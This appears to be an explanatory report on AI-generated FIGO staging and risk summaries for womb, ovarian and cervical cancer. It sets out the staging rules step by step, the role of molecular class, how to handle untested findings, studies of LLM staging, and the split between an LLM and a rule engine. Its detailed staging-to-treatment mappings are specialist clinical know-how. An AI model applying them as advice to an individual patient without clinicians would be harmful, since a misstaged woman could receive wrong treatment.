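# Clinician Oversight and Safety Evidence for AI-Generated Staging and Risk Summaries in Gynaecological Cancer

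## What an AI staging summary contains and what depends on it

Gynaecological cancers are cancers of the female reproductive organs, chiefly the womb, ovaries and cervix. After diagnosis, doctors stage the cancer by establishing how far it has spread and recording the result as a short code, such as IB or IIIC1, under rules published by the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO). Much of the treatment depends on that code. An AI staging summary is a short, software-generated text that lists the findings in one patient's record and the stage they indicate, often with a risk grade and sometimes with a treatment suggestion. Many systems that write these summaries use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read and write ordinary language.

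Here is an invented summary for a woman who has had an operation for endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb.

> Age 62. Total hysterectomy, removal of both ovaries and tubes, sentinel node biopsy.
>
> Endometrioid carcinoma, grade 2. Myometrial invasion 60%. LVSI focal. No cervical stromal invasion. Sentinel nodes 0/4 positive. Mismatch repair deficient (MMRd), no pathogenic POLE mutation, p53 normal.
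>
> FIGO 2023 stage IBm MMRd. Intermediate risk.
>
> Consider vaginal brachytherapy.

### Findings, stage, risk group and suggestion

The second paragraph of the summary lists the staging inputs, which are the individual findings the staging rules require. The system should have copied each one from the record. Myometrial invasion is how deeply the tumour has grown into the muscular wall of the womb. Lymphovascular space invasion (LVSI) means there are tumour cells in small lymph or blood vessels. Pathologists record LVSI as absent, focal or substantial, and FIGO 2023 defines substantial as five or more affected vessels.

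Copying a finding into the summary can be difficult because the record may well contain conflicting values. An MRI report from before the operation might put the invasion at less than half of the muscle, while the pathology report puts it at 60%. The pathology figure counts, because endometrial cancer is staged on what the surgeon removes and the pathologist examines (Berek, Matias-Guiu and colleagues, 2023, *FIGO staging of endometrial cancer*). Pathology findings also depend on judgement, so a summary can copy the report accurately and still be wrong. Berek and colleagues note that pathologists differ considerably over whether a tumour has invaded the cervical stroma (the supporting tissue of the cervix), and they warn of artefacts that resemble LVSI.

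The stage follows from the findings by rule, so anyone with the findings and the staging table can repeat this step. In FIGO 2023, a low-grade endometrioid tumour is stage IB if it invades half or more of the muscle, has no LVSI or only focal LVSI, and has not spread beyond the body of the womb. The "m" and "MMRd" add the tumour's molecular class.

The risk group is also set by rules, but these are in a different document from the staging rules. ESGO's *Management of Patients with Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026), the pocket edition of a guideline by the European societies for gynaecological oncology, radiotherapy and pathology, places stage IB MMRd tumours at intermediate risk. Because the two documents have separate editions, a summary can give the correct stage but the wrong risk group.

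The last line of the summary is a matter of judgement. For women at intermediate risk, ESGO advises doctors to consider vaginal brachytherapy, which is radiotherapy from a source inside the vagina. Its guideline also allows doctors to omit further treatment, especially for women under 60 or with low-grade tumours. This woman is 62 and her tumour is low-grade, so both options are open to her, but the invented summary leaves one out. The choice depends on her general health and how she weighs a modest risk of recurrence against side effects.

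That decision belongs to the woman and her tumour board, the meeting of specialists that agrees a patient's stage and treatment (many hospitals call it the multidisciplinary team, or MDT). The *ESGO–ESTRO–ESP guidelines for the management of patients with endometrial carcinoma* (Concin, Matias-Guiu and colleagues, 2025; the full text behind the pocket edition) recommend that doctors plan staging and treatment at such a meeting and counsel patients on the alternatives.

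Some developers build the same division into the software. In *EndoGov* (2026), a system that assigns endometrial risk groups, several AI components extract the findings and another applies the guideline's rules to them. Most of the remaining errors arose in detecting molecular findings, before the rules were applied. This is a reason to check a summary's findings before its stage, even though readers look at the stage first.

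### Stage, TNM, grade and risk

FIGO stages run from I to IV. Broadly, stage I cancer is confined to the organ where it began, and stage IV cancer has spread to the bladder, the bowel or distant organs. openEHR's *FIGO staging of gynaecological cancer*, a data model for recording stages in electronic records, notes that each gynaecological cancer has its own criteria and that FIGO periodically updates them. A reader therefore needs to know the organ and the edition to interpret "stage IB". *2023 FIGO staging system for endometrial cancer* gives accurate prognosis as the first purpose of staging and identifying groups that matter for treatment as the second.

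Doctors use TNM staging for most other cancers, and gynaecological records often include it too. TNM records the tumour (T), lymph nodes (N) and distant metastases (M) in separate categories, then combines them into an overall stage. For example, *Commercial large language models for oral cavity cancer staging* collected a T category, an N category and an overall stage from every model for each of 104 MRI reports. FIGO puts everything into one code. If the pathologist had found a 1 mm deposit in one of our patient's pelvic nodes, her TNM N category would change to pN1(mi), for micrometastasis, and her T category would stay the same, while her whole FIGO 2023 stage would change from IB to IIIC1i.

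Tumour grade describes how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope, regardless of how far it has spread. For endometrioid tumours, the pathologist mainly estimates how much of the tumour grows in solid sheets: up to 5% is grade 1, 6–50% is grade 2 and more than 50% is grade 3. If the cell nuclei are unusually abnormal, a grade 1 or 2 tumour moves up one grade. Grade and stage are easy to confuse because grade is one of the inputs to the FIGO 2023 stage, and "grade 2" and "stage II" can appear a line apart in the same letter.

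A risk group is a category that a guideline assigns by rule from stage, tumour type and molecular class, and doctors use it to choose treatment after surgery. ESGO ties each group to an estimated risk of recurrence within five years: below 8% for low risk, 8–14% for intermediate, 15–24% for high–intermediate and 25% or more for high. There is also an uncertain-risk group, for cases where data are scarce. A predicted risk, by contrast, is a probability that a statistical or machine-learning model estimates for one patient. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer* explores such predictions. A clinician can check a risk group against the guideline but has no such reference for a predicted risk.

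Molecular class needs a little more explanation, because in endometrial cancer it can override the rest. Francoeur, Ayoub and colleagues (2025), in *Drug discovery in advanced and recurrent endometrial cancer*, trace it to a genomic study of 2013 that sorted these tumours into four types. Hospitals now approximate them with simpler tests:

- POLE-mutated (POLEmut): sequencing finds a harmful mutation in POLE, a gene for copying DNA.
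- Mismatch repair deficient (MMRd): staining shows the loss of proteins that correct copying errors.
- p53 abnormal (p53abn): staining shows an abnormal pattern of the protein p53.
- No specific molecular profile (NSMP): none of the above.

When a tumour has more than one of these features, a POLE mutation takes precedence over the others, and mismatch repair deficiency takes precedence over abnormal p53.

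### Who supplies the inputs

Pathologists can examine only the tissue that surgeons remove. ESGO recommends sentinel node biopsy, the removal of the first nodes to which the tumour drains, for all patients whose cancer appears confined to the womb. If the surgeon removed no nodes, a summary that reads "nodes negative" is wrong to imply that nodes were examined and found free of cancer.

Pathology supplies most of the inputs in our example: tumour type, grade, depth of invasion, LVSI, cervical stromal involvement, and the size of any deposit in a node. The molecular tests use the same tissue, often from the biopsy taken before the operation, so their results may be in an older report than the rest.

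Imaging before surgery shows less than pathology does afterwards. *MRI and Endometrial Cancer After FIGO 2023* (Gennarini, Ninkova and colleagues, 2026) describes MRI as the best scan for local staging. Radiologists use it to judge muscle invasion, the cervical stroma, the ovaries and enlarged nodes. They cannot see LVSI or molecular class on a routine scan, and micrometastases are too small to show up reliably. *Pelvic MRI in Endometrial Cancer Staging* (Avesani, Bonatti and colleagues, 2026) found that MRI and final pathology agreed less often on the substage under FIGO 2023 than under the previous edition, mainly because MRI missed minimal muscle invasion and micrometastases. A summary written before the operation can therefore offer only a provisional stage, and should label it as provisional.

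Many women with advanced cervical cancer have no operation, so no pathologist examines the whole tumour, and the stage is based on clinical examination, biopsy and scans. In 2018 FIGO added CT, MRI and ultrasound to its cervical cancer staging system, as *Diagnostic value of routine endoscopic studies in staging locally advanced cervical cancer* describes.

### How a different stage changes treatment

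The following examples use the woman in the summary again, changing one finding at a time. Her age, operation, tumour grade, depth of invasion and clear nodes stay the same. The treatments are those in ESGO's guideline.

| Finding that changes | FIGO 2023 stage | Risk group | Treatment after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | IBm MMRd | Intermediate | Consider vaginal brachytherapy; no further treatment is also an option |
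| LVSI substantial, not focal | IIBm MMRd | High–intermediate | External beam radiotherapy to the pelvis; vaginal brachytherapy is an alternative |
| p53 abnormal, mismatch repair normal | IICm p53abn | High | External beam radiotherapy with chemotherapy; chemotherapy with or without brachytherapy is an alternative |
| Harmful POLE mutation | IAm POLEmut | Low | None |

One word in a pathology report or one laboratory result can determine whether she has no treatment or months of chemotherapy and radiotherapy. If her tumour were both mismatch repair deficient (MMRd) and p53 abnormal, it would count as MMRd and she would stay in the top row. A system that picked up only the p53 result would put her in the third row.

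The FIGO edition matters as much. Francoeur and colleagues compare the 2009 and 2023 rules. Under FIGO 2009, which used neither LVSI nor molecular class, all four rows would be stage IB.

Some of the evidence for treating endometrial cancer by molecular class comes from PORTEC-3, a trial described by Francoeur and colleagues that compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus chemotherapy in high-risk disease. Among patients with p53 abnormal tumours, relapse-free survival was 59% with chemotherapy and 36% without it. Among those with POLE mutations, it was 100% with chemotherapy and 97% without it. The difference in the p53 abnormal group is large, but researchers sorted the patients by class only after the trial. Critics of FIGO 2023 point to the shortage of prospective data and to hospitals that cannot get the tests. Concin and colleagues strongly recommend molecular classification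 for every endometrial carcinoma, and they grade the evidence for it at level IV, meaning retrospective studies.

In cervical cancer, a metastasis in a single lymph node can change the usual treatment from surgery to chemoradiotherapy. A 3 cm tumour confined to the cervix is stage IB2 under FIGO 2018, and surgeons usually treat it with radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb and surrounding tissue. If a scan shows a metastasis in a pelvic node, the stage becomes IIIC1, although the tumour in the cervix is no larger. Patients then usually have definitive chemoradiotherapy instead of hysterectomy, which combines external beam radiotherapy, brachytherapy and platinum-based chemotherapy.

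In ovarian cancer, the stage often determines whether to give chemotherapy. A low-grade tumour inside one ovary with its capsule intact is stage IA in FIGO 2014 (ovary), and after a thorough staging operation most women need no further treatment. Tumour deposits on the abdominal lining beyond the pelvis make the cancer stage III, for which chemotherapy, typically carboplatin and paclitaxel, is standard. A confident "stage IA" is poorly supported if the surgeon took no biopsies from the abdomen to check for spread.

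### Three kinds of system

Published studies use "AI staging" for at least three different tasks.

Some systems work from written clinical reports. *Towards Automated FIGO Staging in Radiology* (Martín-Noguerol and Luna, 2026) compared three ways of prompting a general-purpose LLM, using the free text of 261 MRI reports on cervical cancer and 555 on endometrial cancer. *Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Smart Virtual Assistant in Locally Advanced Cervical Cancer* describes an earlier system that built a one-page dashboard for each of 96 patients from their MRI, PET-CT and examination reports. The dashboard marks where two tests give conflicting findings for the same part of the body, which is arguably more useful to a tumour board than a single answer that leaves the conflict out.

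Other systems work on the images themselves, either scans or digitised pathology slides. *MRI-based deep-learning radiomics nomogram for differentiating FIGO 2023 stage I* (Chu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the MRI scans of 1,006 women from three hospitals. A radiologist outlined each tumour by hand, slice by slice. The model combined image features with a blood marker and the presence of abdominal pain to give a probability used to distinguish stage I from stages II–IV. This distinction is useful before an operation because women with stage I disease may be candidates for less radical or fertility-sparing treatment. However, the model gives only a probability, with no list of findings, so a clinician cannot check the result against the FIGO table.

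A third group of systems takes a case summary typed by a clinician, much like the second paragraph of our example, and returns a stage or some advice. Ordinary chatbots belong to this group when doctors use them this way. Tests of what LLMs know about guidelines are closely related. Pavone, Innocenzi and colleagues (2025) ran one for cervical cancer in *Assessing the Accuracy of Large Language Models on European Guidelines*.

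Results from one of these tasks do not apply to another, because each starts after people have done a different amount of the work. A clinician who types a case has already found the pathology report, chosen it over the MRI, noticed that the LVSI was focal and left out everything irrelevant. A high score on typed cases therefore shows that a model can apply the rules to clean inputs, but not that it can find those inputs in forty pages of letters and scans or notice when one is missing.

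A system that reads reports is limited by what they contain. If our patient's LVSI had been substantial, a system given only her MRI report would still have assigned stage IB, even if it had read the report correctly. Whether that counts as an error depends on the study's reference standard, the answer treated as correct. Stage IB would be correct against the stage an expert would assign from the same MRI report, but wrong against final pathology.

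In their study of an image model, Chu and colleagues excluded 22 women with poor-quality scans and 15 whose tumours were invisible or too small to outline, so their results do not cover such patients. A hospital without a radiologist to draw the outlines could not run the model as tested. Before relying on any published figure, a hospital needs to know what input the system received in the study, who prepared it, and whether its own clinicians will supply the same input.

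## Setting out the FIGO rules so that a stage can be checked

To check a stage, a clinician needs the FIGO rules arranged so that they lead from a list of findings to one stage. FIGO does not publish them that way. Its 2023 paper on endometrial cancer, by Berek and colleagues, spreads them across a table of substages, a second table for molecular class, long footnotes and several pages of explanation, and some rules appear in only one of these places. The procedure below lists the same rules in the order a clinician applies them.

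### Endometrial cancer: from findings to substage

The checker first collects the staging inputs from the record:

- tumour type and, if the tumour is endometrioid, its grade
- depth of invasion into the muscle: none, less than half, or half or more
- LVSI: none, focal or substantial
- invasion of the cervical stroma
- spread to the serosa (the outer covering of the womb), ovaries, tubes, vagina or parametria (the tissue beside the womb)
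- deposits on the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen, and whether they lie inside or beyond the pelvis
- lymph nodes: which ones the surgeon removed, which contain cancer, and the size of the deposit
- invasion of the bladder or bowel lining, and distant metastases
- molecular class, with a note of any test that nobody has done

FIGO 2023 divides tumour types into two groups. Grade 1 and 2 endometrioid tumours are "non-aggressive". The "aggressive" group contains grade 3 endometrioid, serous, clear cell, undifferentiated, mixed, mesonephric-like and gastrointestinal-type mucinous carcinomas, and carcinosarcoma.

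Node deposits larger than 2 mm are macrometastases, and those of 0.2–2 mm are micrometastases. Pathologists record anything smaller as isolated tumour cells, which do not change the stage. Some other findings look like staging criteria but do not change the stage either: cancer in the glands of the cervix without stromal invasion, cancer cells in fluid washed from the abdomen, and loose tumour fragments inside a fallopian tube.

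The questions run from the most distant spread to the least, so the first "yes" gives the substage.

| Step | Question | Substage if yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant metastasis, or cancer in nodes outside the abdomen or above the renal vessels? | IVC |
| 2 | Peritoneal deposits beyond the pelvis? | IVB |
| 3 | Invasion of the bladder or bowel lining? | IVA |
| 4 | Metastasis in para-aortic nodes, up to the renal vessels? | IIIC2i (micro) or IIIC2ii (macro) |
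| 5 | Metastasis in pelvic nodes? | IIIC1i (micro) or IIIC1ii (macro) |
| 6 | Deposits on the pelvic peritoneum? | IIIB2 |
| 7 | Spread to the vagina or parametria? | IIIB1 |
| 8 | Spread to or through the serosa, or to the layer just beneath it? | IIIA2 |
| 9 | Spread to an ovary or tube? | IIIA1, or IA3 if every condition below holds |
| 10 | Aggressive type with any muscle invasion? | IIC |
| 11 | Aggressive type confined to a polyp or the endometrium? | IC |
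| 12 | Non-aggressive type with substantial LVSI? | IIB |
| 13 | Non-aggressive type in the cervical stroma? | IIA |
| 14 | Non-aggressive type through half or more of the muscle? | IB |
| 15 | Non-aggressive type through less than half of the muscle? | IA2 |
| 16 | Non-aggressive type confined to a polyp or the endometrium? | IA1 |

Step 9 is the easiest to get wrong. Stage IA3 is for low-grade endometrioid cancer in both the womb and an ovary, a combination with a good prognosis. The tumour must have invaded less than half of the womb's muscle, with no substantial LVSI and no other metastasis. Only one ovary may contain cancer, and its capsule must be intact. If any of these conditions is not met, the stage is IIIA1.

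Steps 12 and 13 are in that order because a low-grade tumour that has substantial LVSI and also invades the cervical stroma fits both IIB and IIA. Berek and colleagues assign substantial LVSI to IIB "regardless of local tumor spread", so IIB takes priority. That phrase is in the text of their paper but not in FIGO's table.

The table also has no substage for an aggressive tumour that invades the cervical stroma but not the muscle, although such a tumour fits the general description of stage II. These tumours must be rare, but software that has to return a substage will return a wrong one, so these cases should go to the tumour board.

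### The molecular step

Molecular class comes last. It can change the stage only if the answer so far is stage I or II:

- A harmful POLE mutation makes the stage IAm POLEmut, whatever the tumour type, the LVSI or the state of the cervical stroma.
- Abnormal p53 with any invasion of the muscle makes the stage IICm p53abn.
- MMRd and NSMP leave the substage as it was and only add to the code, as in IBm MMRd.

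In stages III and IV, the checker adds the molecular class to the code in the same way, but the stage does not change. About 5% of tumours have more than one molecular feature, and for these POLE takes precedence over mismatch repair, which takes precedence over p53.

The p53 rule requires myometrial invasion, but secondary sources can omit that condition. The review *Emerging Advances in Endometrial Cancer* states that the rule applies regardless of myometrial invasion. A program based on that sentence would move a serous tumour confined to the endometrium from stage IC to IIC.

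FIGO does not say which stage applies when a tumour meets the conditions for IA3 and also has abnormal p53. *2023 FIGO Staging of Endometrial Cancer with Molecular Classification* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such patients and places them in IICm p53abn. That is a defensible reading, but FIGO's molecular table describes tumours confined to the body of the womb, and these had reached an ovary. A hospital that meets this case needs a written local decision so that everyone checking the stage applies the same rule.

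### Misprints in FIGO's own text

The first online version of the original paper also contains errors. Berek and colleagues described stage II as invasion of the cervical stroma "with extrauterine extension" when they meant "without". They also printed "IIICii" for IIIC1ii, and a footnote gave IIIA2 for ovarian spread where the table gives IIIA1. The reprint in the *Journal of Gynecologic Oncology* corrects all three errors, but copies of the first version are still online, where a developer or a retrieval system can retrieve them.

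The reprint still contains errors. A table note defines isolated tumour cells as 0.2 mm or larger, while the text correctly defines them as up to 0.2 mm. One passage refers to a substage "IIC2m", which does not exist. The closing summary omits high-grade endometrioid carcinoma from the types that make a tumour stage IIC, although the table and the main text include it. Anyone encoding the rules for a computer should therefore work from the corrected tables, check each rule against the explanatory text, and record which printing they used.

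### Cervical cancer under FIGO 2018

The cervical rules are shorter and almost entirely anatomical. Bhatla, Berek and colleagues (2019) set them out in *Revised FIGO staging for carcinoma of the cervix uteri*.

| Stage | Extent of the cancer |
|---|---|
| IA | Visible only under the microscope, up to 5 mm deep (IA1 and IA2 divide at 3 mm) |
| IB | Larger, but still confined to the cervix: IB1 under 2 cm, IB2 2–4 cm, IB3 above that |
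| II | Upper vagina (IIA) or parametria (IIB) |
| IIIA, IIIB | Lower third of the vagina (IIIA); pelvic wall or a blocked kidney (IIIB) |
| IIIC | Pelvic nodes (IIIC1) or para-aortic nodes (IIIC2), whatever the size of the tumour |
| IV | Lining of the bladder or rectum (IVA); distant organs (IVB) |

For stage IIIC, the clinician adds "r" if the evidence comes from imaging or "p" if it comes from pathology. Cancer in a pelvic node is staged IIIC1r if a scan shows it and IIIC1p if a pathologist finds it. MSD Manual's *FIGO Staging of Cervical Carcinoma* adds that clinicians should always document the type of scan or pathology technique. If a summary omits the letter, the reader can't tell whether anyone has seen cancer cells in the node.

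Pathology supersedes imaging and clinical findings. A woman with a 3 cm tumour may be staged IIIC1r because a scan shows suspicious nodes. If the surgeon then removes those nodes and the pathologist finds no cancer in them, her stage returns to IB2. When the stage is in doubt, FIGO 2018 assigns the lower one. The 2023 endometrial paper has no such general rule.

Two more differences can cause errors in a system that handles both cancers. LVSI never changes the stage of a cervical cancer. According to the Royal College of Pathologists, neither isolated tumour cells nor micrometastases move a cervical cancer to stage III, whereas a micrometastasis in a pelvic node makes an endometrial cancer IIIC1i. Other versions of the FIGO 2018 table count micrometastases as stage IIIC, so a hospital should decide which version to follow before it tests any software on node-positive cases.

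### One tumour, three stages

Suppose a pathologist reports a high-grade (grade 3) endometrioid tumour that has invaded 60% of the muscle. There is no LVSI, the cervix is clear and the nodes are negative.

The imaging review *Endometrial Cancer* explains that FIGO 2009 divided stage I only by how deeply the tumour invaded the muscle of the uterus. Tumours that invaded less than half of the muscle's thickness were IA, and those that invaded more than half were IB. This tumour is stage IB under those rules.

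Under FIGO 2023 without molecular results, the checker answers "no" to steps 1–9. Step 10 applies because the tumour is an aggressive type with muscle invasion, so the stage is IIC. The 60% no longer matters, since 5% would have given the same stage.

If sequencing then finds a harmful POLE mutation, the stage becomes IAm POLEmut, regardless of grade or depth. The woman's stage has gone from IB to IIC to IA without any change in the tumour since the operation.

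FIGO chose the middle answer as a deliberate default. Berek and colleagues describe high-grade endometrioid tumours as a mixed group, with an excellent prognosis if they have a POLE mutation and a poor one if p53 is abnormal. These types can't be told apart without molecular tests, so FIGO grouped untested tumours with the aggressive types to avoid undertreatment. "Stage IIC" can therefore mean that a tumour is aggressive or that its molecular tests are incomplete, and the missing "m" is the only sign of the difference in the code.

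### Why "not tested" is not "normal"

The same tumour shows what goes wrong when software fills a blank with a normal result.

| Molecular results in the record | FIGO 2023 stage | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | IIC | The class; a POLE mutation would make it IAm |
| p53 and mismatch repair normal, POLE not tested | IIC | Whether the class is NSMP or POLEmut |
| p53 abnormal, POLE not tested | IIC for now | Whether a POLE mutation overrides the p53 result |
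| All three tested, only p53 abnormal | IICm p53abn | Nothing |
| Harmful POLE mutation | IAm POLEmut | Nothing |

In the second row, a system that treats the missing POLE test as negative would write "IICm NSMP", although the laboratory has excluded only two of the other three classes. The stage would look right and might match the reference standard in a study. But if the tumour has a POLE mutation, the woman may have radiotherapy and chemotherapy that the ESGO guideline would not have recommended.

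A low-grade tumour can instead be understaged. If it has invaded 60% of the way through the muscle and nobody has stained it for p53, it is stage IB on the evidence so far. A system that fills in "p53 normal" will report stage IB as final, although an abnormal result would make it IICm.

These gaps are common in real records. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Prognostic Stratification with the FIGO 2023 Staging System in Endometrial Cancer*, had molecular data for 552 of 2,969 patients (18.6%). They knew the p53 status of 506 and the mismatch repair status of 230. Because their hospital did not routinely test for POLE mutations, they could not work out how many tumours were NSMP. Testing can also fail. Zhao and colleagues tried to classify all 720 of their patients but could not classify 2.8% because they lacked tissue.

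A staging input needs at least four possible entries: normal, abnormal, not tested, and tested without a usable result. LVSI that the pathologist did not mention and nodes that the surgeon did not remove must also be distinguished from normal findings. A missing finding does not always affect the stage. If the para-aortic nodes contain a macrometastasis and nothing has spread further, the stage is IIIC2ii whatever the molecular results. Running the staging procedure with each value the missing finding could take shows whether it matters. If every run gives the same substage, the stage is safe to report. Otherwise, the summary should give the possible stages and name the missing finding.

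### Borderline LVSI and conflicting reports

A low-grade tumour confined to the body of the womb is stage I with four affected vessels but stage IIB with five. Berek and colleagues took this threshold from the World Health Organization's tumour classification and accept that it needs more evidence. Some reporting protocols set the threshold at three or four vessels.

Pathologists also have no agreed standard for whether to count affected vessels on the worst single slide or across all slides, as Zhao and colleagues point out. If one slide has three affected vessels and another has two, the LVSI is focal by the worst slide but substantial by the total of five. With 60% muscle invasion, the first count gives stage IB and the second gives stage IIB. Even expert pathologists disagree about LVSI, and *Prognostic Significance and Clinical Implications of the New FIGO 2023 Staging System* lists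 it with tumour grade and tumour type among the least reproducible findings in endometrial cancer.

Software cannot supply a missing LVSI quantity, but it can copy the pathologist's wording and the vessel count, if there is one. "LVSI present", with no quantity, fits both IB and IIB, so a summary that changes it to "focal" adds a finding that the pathologist did not report. The missing quantity would not change the stage in the worked case above, because a grade 3 tumour with muscle invasion is IIC with or without LVSI.

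When imaging and pathology conflict, pathology takes precedence, but only for tissue that a pathologist has examined. Suppose a scan shows a suspicious para-aortic node and the surgeon removed only pelvic sentinel nodes, all of them clear. The reports do not conflict because they describe different nodes. FIGO 2018 has a notation for this in cervical cancer (IIIC2r), but FIGO 2023 has none for endometrial cancer, so the summary must describe the unresolved node in words.

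Before an operation, the checker may have to use a different edition of the FIGO rules. *Updated Guidelines for the Diagnosis and Treatment of Endometrial Carcinoma* (Sznurkowski, Bodnar and colleagues, 2025) advises Polish hospitals to keep using FIGO 2009 for staging before treatment, because that edition needs only anatomical findings. A woman can then have a correct FIGO 2009 stage in her referral letter and a correct FIGO 2023 stage in her discharge letter.

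### How many patients change stage

Seo and colleagues restaged 2,969 patients who were treated at one hospital in Seoul between 1994 and 2023 and were originally in FIGO 2009 stages I–III. The stage changed for 600 of them (20.2%), rising for 590 and falling for ten. Among those whose stage rose, 477 moved to IC or IIC because of an aggressive tumour type or abnormal p53, and 113 moved to IIB because of substantial LVSI. The share of patients in stage II rose from 5.2% to 21.9%.

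Fuller molecular testing probably changes the stage of more patients. In Zhao and colleagues' cohort, where nearly all patients had a molecular class, 27.4% changed stage, and abnormal p53 accounted for more than half of the moves from stage I to stage II. The two cohorts are not directly comparable, though, because Zhao and colleagues' cohort also had about twice the proportion of non-endometrioid tumours.

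Survival figures for each stage change when the staging rules change. In Seoul, five-year survival in stage I was 2.8 percentage points higher under the new rules because they moved women with a worse outlook out of stage I, not because anyone lived longer. A summary that quotes survival by stage must therefore take the figure from the same edition of the rules as the stage.

Ferrari, Gozzini and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the FIGO 2023 Staging System on the Adjuvant Treatment*, examined how restaging affects adjuvant treatment (treatment after surgery). They took 211 women from one Italian centre, all with a molecular class, and worked out which treatment the guidelines would indicate under each FIGO edition. The results below are for early-stage cancer, regrouped by whether the indicated treatment became lighter or heavier.

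| Treatment indicated under FIGO 2009 | Women | Lighter under FIGO 2023 | Unchanged | Heavier under FIGO 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Vaginal brachytherapy | 48 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| External beam radiotherapy | 63 | 8 | 33 | 22 |
| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | 13 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 176 | 31 | 114 | 31 |

Ferrari and colleagues report that women with early-stage cancer were 16% less likely to need any adjuvant treatment after restaging (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.74–0.95). The table also shows that about a third of the women had a different indication after restaging, and that as many moved to heavier treatment as to lighter.

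The new staging rules do not explain the whole effect, because the researchers also changed guidelines, using an American one for the FIGO 2009 stages and a European one for the FIGO 2023 stages. FIGO 2023 lowers the stage of an early tumour only when it has a POLE mutation, and the entire cohort had only five such tumours. The change of guideline must therefore account for at least 17 of the 22 women whose indicated treatment changed from brachytherapy to none. The figures also count only the treatments the guidelines indicated, without considering a woman's general health, and do not show what anyone received because of restaging.

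### How well clinicians apply the rules

It helps to know how accurately people stage cancers before judging an AI system's accuracy. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Taipei Veterans General Hospital in *A digital application increases the accuracy and reduces the time required*, using an application for Endometrial Cancer Staging (ECAS). They prepared two sets of ten pathology reports and recruited evaluators with different levels of experience. Each evaluator staged one set with the application and the other by looking up the rules in the conventional way, and so served as their own control.

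| | Looking up the rules | With ECAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all evaluators | 58.1% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, gynaecological specialists | 62.6% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy, others | 52.4% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy, cases with molecular class | 49.0% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy, stage IA3 cases | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Time, all evaluators | 1,152 seconds | 897 seconds |

Specialists got more than a third of the stages wrong even with the rules available. They took 795 seconds with the application and 890 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, so its main benefit to them was accuracy. Non-specialists were both faster and more accurate with the application.

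The 58% is not an error rate for ordinary practice, because it comes from a test that the researchers designed, which included complicated cases and gave the evaluators no tumour board to correct them. Twenty reports are also a narrow sample of a hospital's cases. Still, the study gives buyers of AI staging systems a useful baseline. A system that reaches 80% on similar reports would be more accurate than a clinician with a printed table but less accurate than a clinician with a simple application, and the comparison with the application is the one that matters for a purchase.

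### The dispute over FIGO 2023

The Taipei results support the most common complaint about the new edition, that it is too complicated. Ferrari and colleagues call it non-intuitive and out of reach for most centres. They cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of Italian centres sequenced POLE, and an estimate that doctors must test 17 women to change the recommended treatment for one. Pathologists have objected that FIGO based stages on findings they cannot yet reproduce reliably, such as the amount of LVSI. Sznurkowski and colleagues fear that the system will widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals.

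Zhao and colleagues favour the new FIGO 2023 edition overall, but they object that it leaves out whether cancer cells are found in the abdominal washings. In their cohort, women with this finding had about six times the risk of death after adjustment for other factors. However, only 24 women had it, and other studies conflict.

Matias-Guiu, Lax and colleagues, who include seven of the nine authors named on the 2023 rules, defend those rules against critics in *FIGO 2023 staging for endometrial cancer, when, if it is not now?* They cite several validation studies in which the new stages predicted outcome more precisely than the old ones. They also stress that molecular testing is not mandatory, so a hospital without sequencing can still assign a stage.

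Seo and colleagues' results give limited support to the claim about prediction. The concordance index, which measures how often a system correctly ranks which of two patients will do worse (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.823 to 0.846 for overall survival and barely changed for progression-free survival. The gain is modest and comes from a retrospective study in which most patients had no molecular data. The second answer is weaker because, even if testing is optional, the worked case is stage IIC in a hospital that cannot sequence POLE and stage IA in one that can.

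This stems from a disagreement about what a stage is for. *The new 2023 endometrial cancer FIGO staging system* (Palmieri and Fotopoulou, 2025) reports on a meeting where gynaecological oncologists and pathologists asked whether a stage should predict outcome and guide treatment, or simply give doctors a common language for describing how far a cancer has spread. FIGO 2009 served the second purpose, and FIGO 2023 is intended to serve both.

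Sznurkowski and colleagues advise against rearranging the risk groups for adjuvant treatment around FIGO 2023 until randomised trials have tested it. They grade this advice as expert opinion, the weakest level of evidence, but it means hospitals will keep using both editions for some years. A clinician can work out the stage under the other edition in a minute or two if the staging summary lists every finding alongside the stage and its edition. If the summary gives only the stage code, someone has to go back to the pathology report.

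## Dividing the work between the language model and fixed rules

Once someone has put the FIGO rules in order, an ordinary program called a rule engine can apply them, and it always returns the same stage for the same inputs. Developers of a staging system must decide which steps to give to the LLM and which to the rule engine.

### Three routes from record to stage

The woman in the earlier invented summary, whose cancer is stage IBm MMRd, might also have an MRI report in her record that describes invasion through less than half of the muscle's thickness.

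In direct staging, the developer sends the LLM a patient's reports and asks for the stage. The model has to locate the findings, choose pathology over MRI, recall the FIGO table from its training and apply it, all in one answer. It can make an error at any of these steps, including recalling the wrong edition of the table. If it wrongly answers "IA2", a reviewer can discover the mistake only by staging the case again, and still won't know whether the model took the depth of invasion from the MRI report or recalled the table incorrectly. The developer can ask for an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

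In guideline prompting, the developer adds the rules to the request, either in full or as passages that a search program retrieves. This fixes which edition of the rules is supplied, but the search can return the wrong passage and the model can still misapply the right one. A reviewer can read the rules the model received but can't confirm that it followed them. In Martín-Noguerol and Luna's prompting strategies for MRI reports, the model also chose the stage.

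In *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a program that uses written rules to stage breast cancer from pathology reports. It retrieves five passages from the TNM manual of the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC), and an LLM condenses them once into a short list of rules that accompanies every report. Clinicians can correct the list before it is used. In a variant, the LLM writes the rules after reading 100 pathology reports, without the manual or any correct answers. Those rules need closer review because they depend on the model's existing knowledge of staging.

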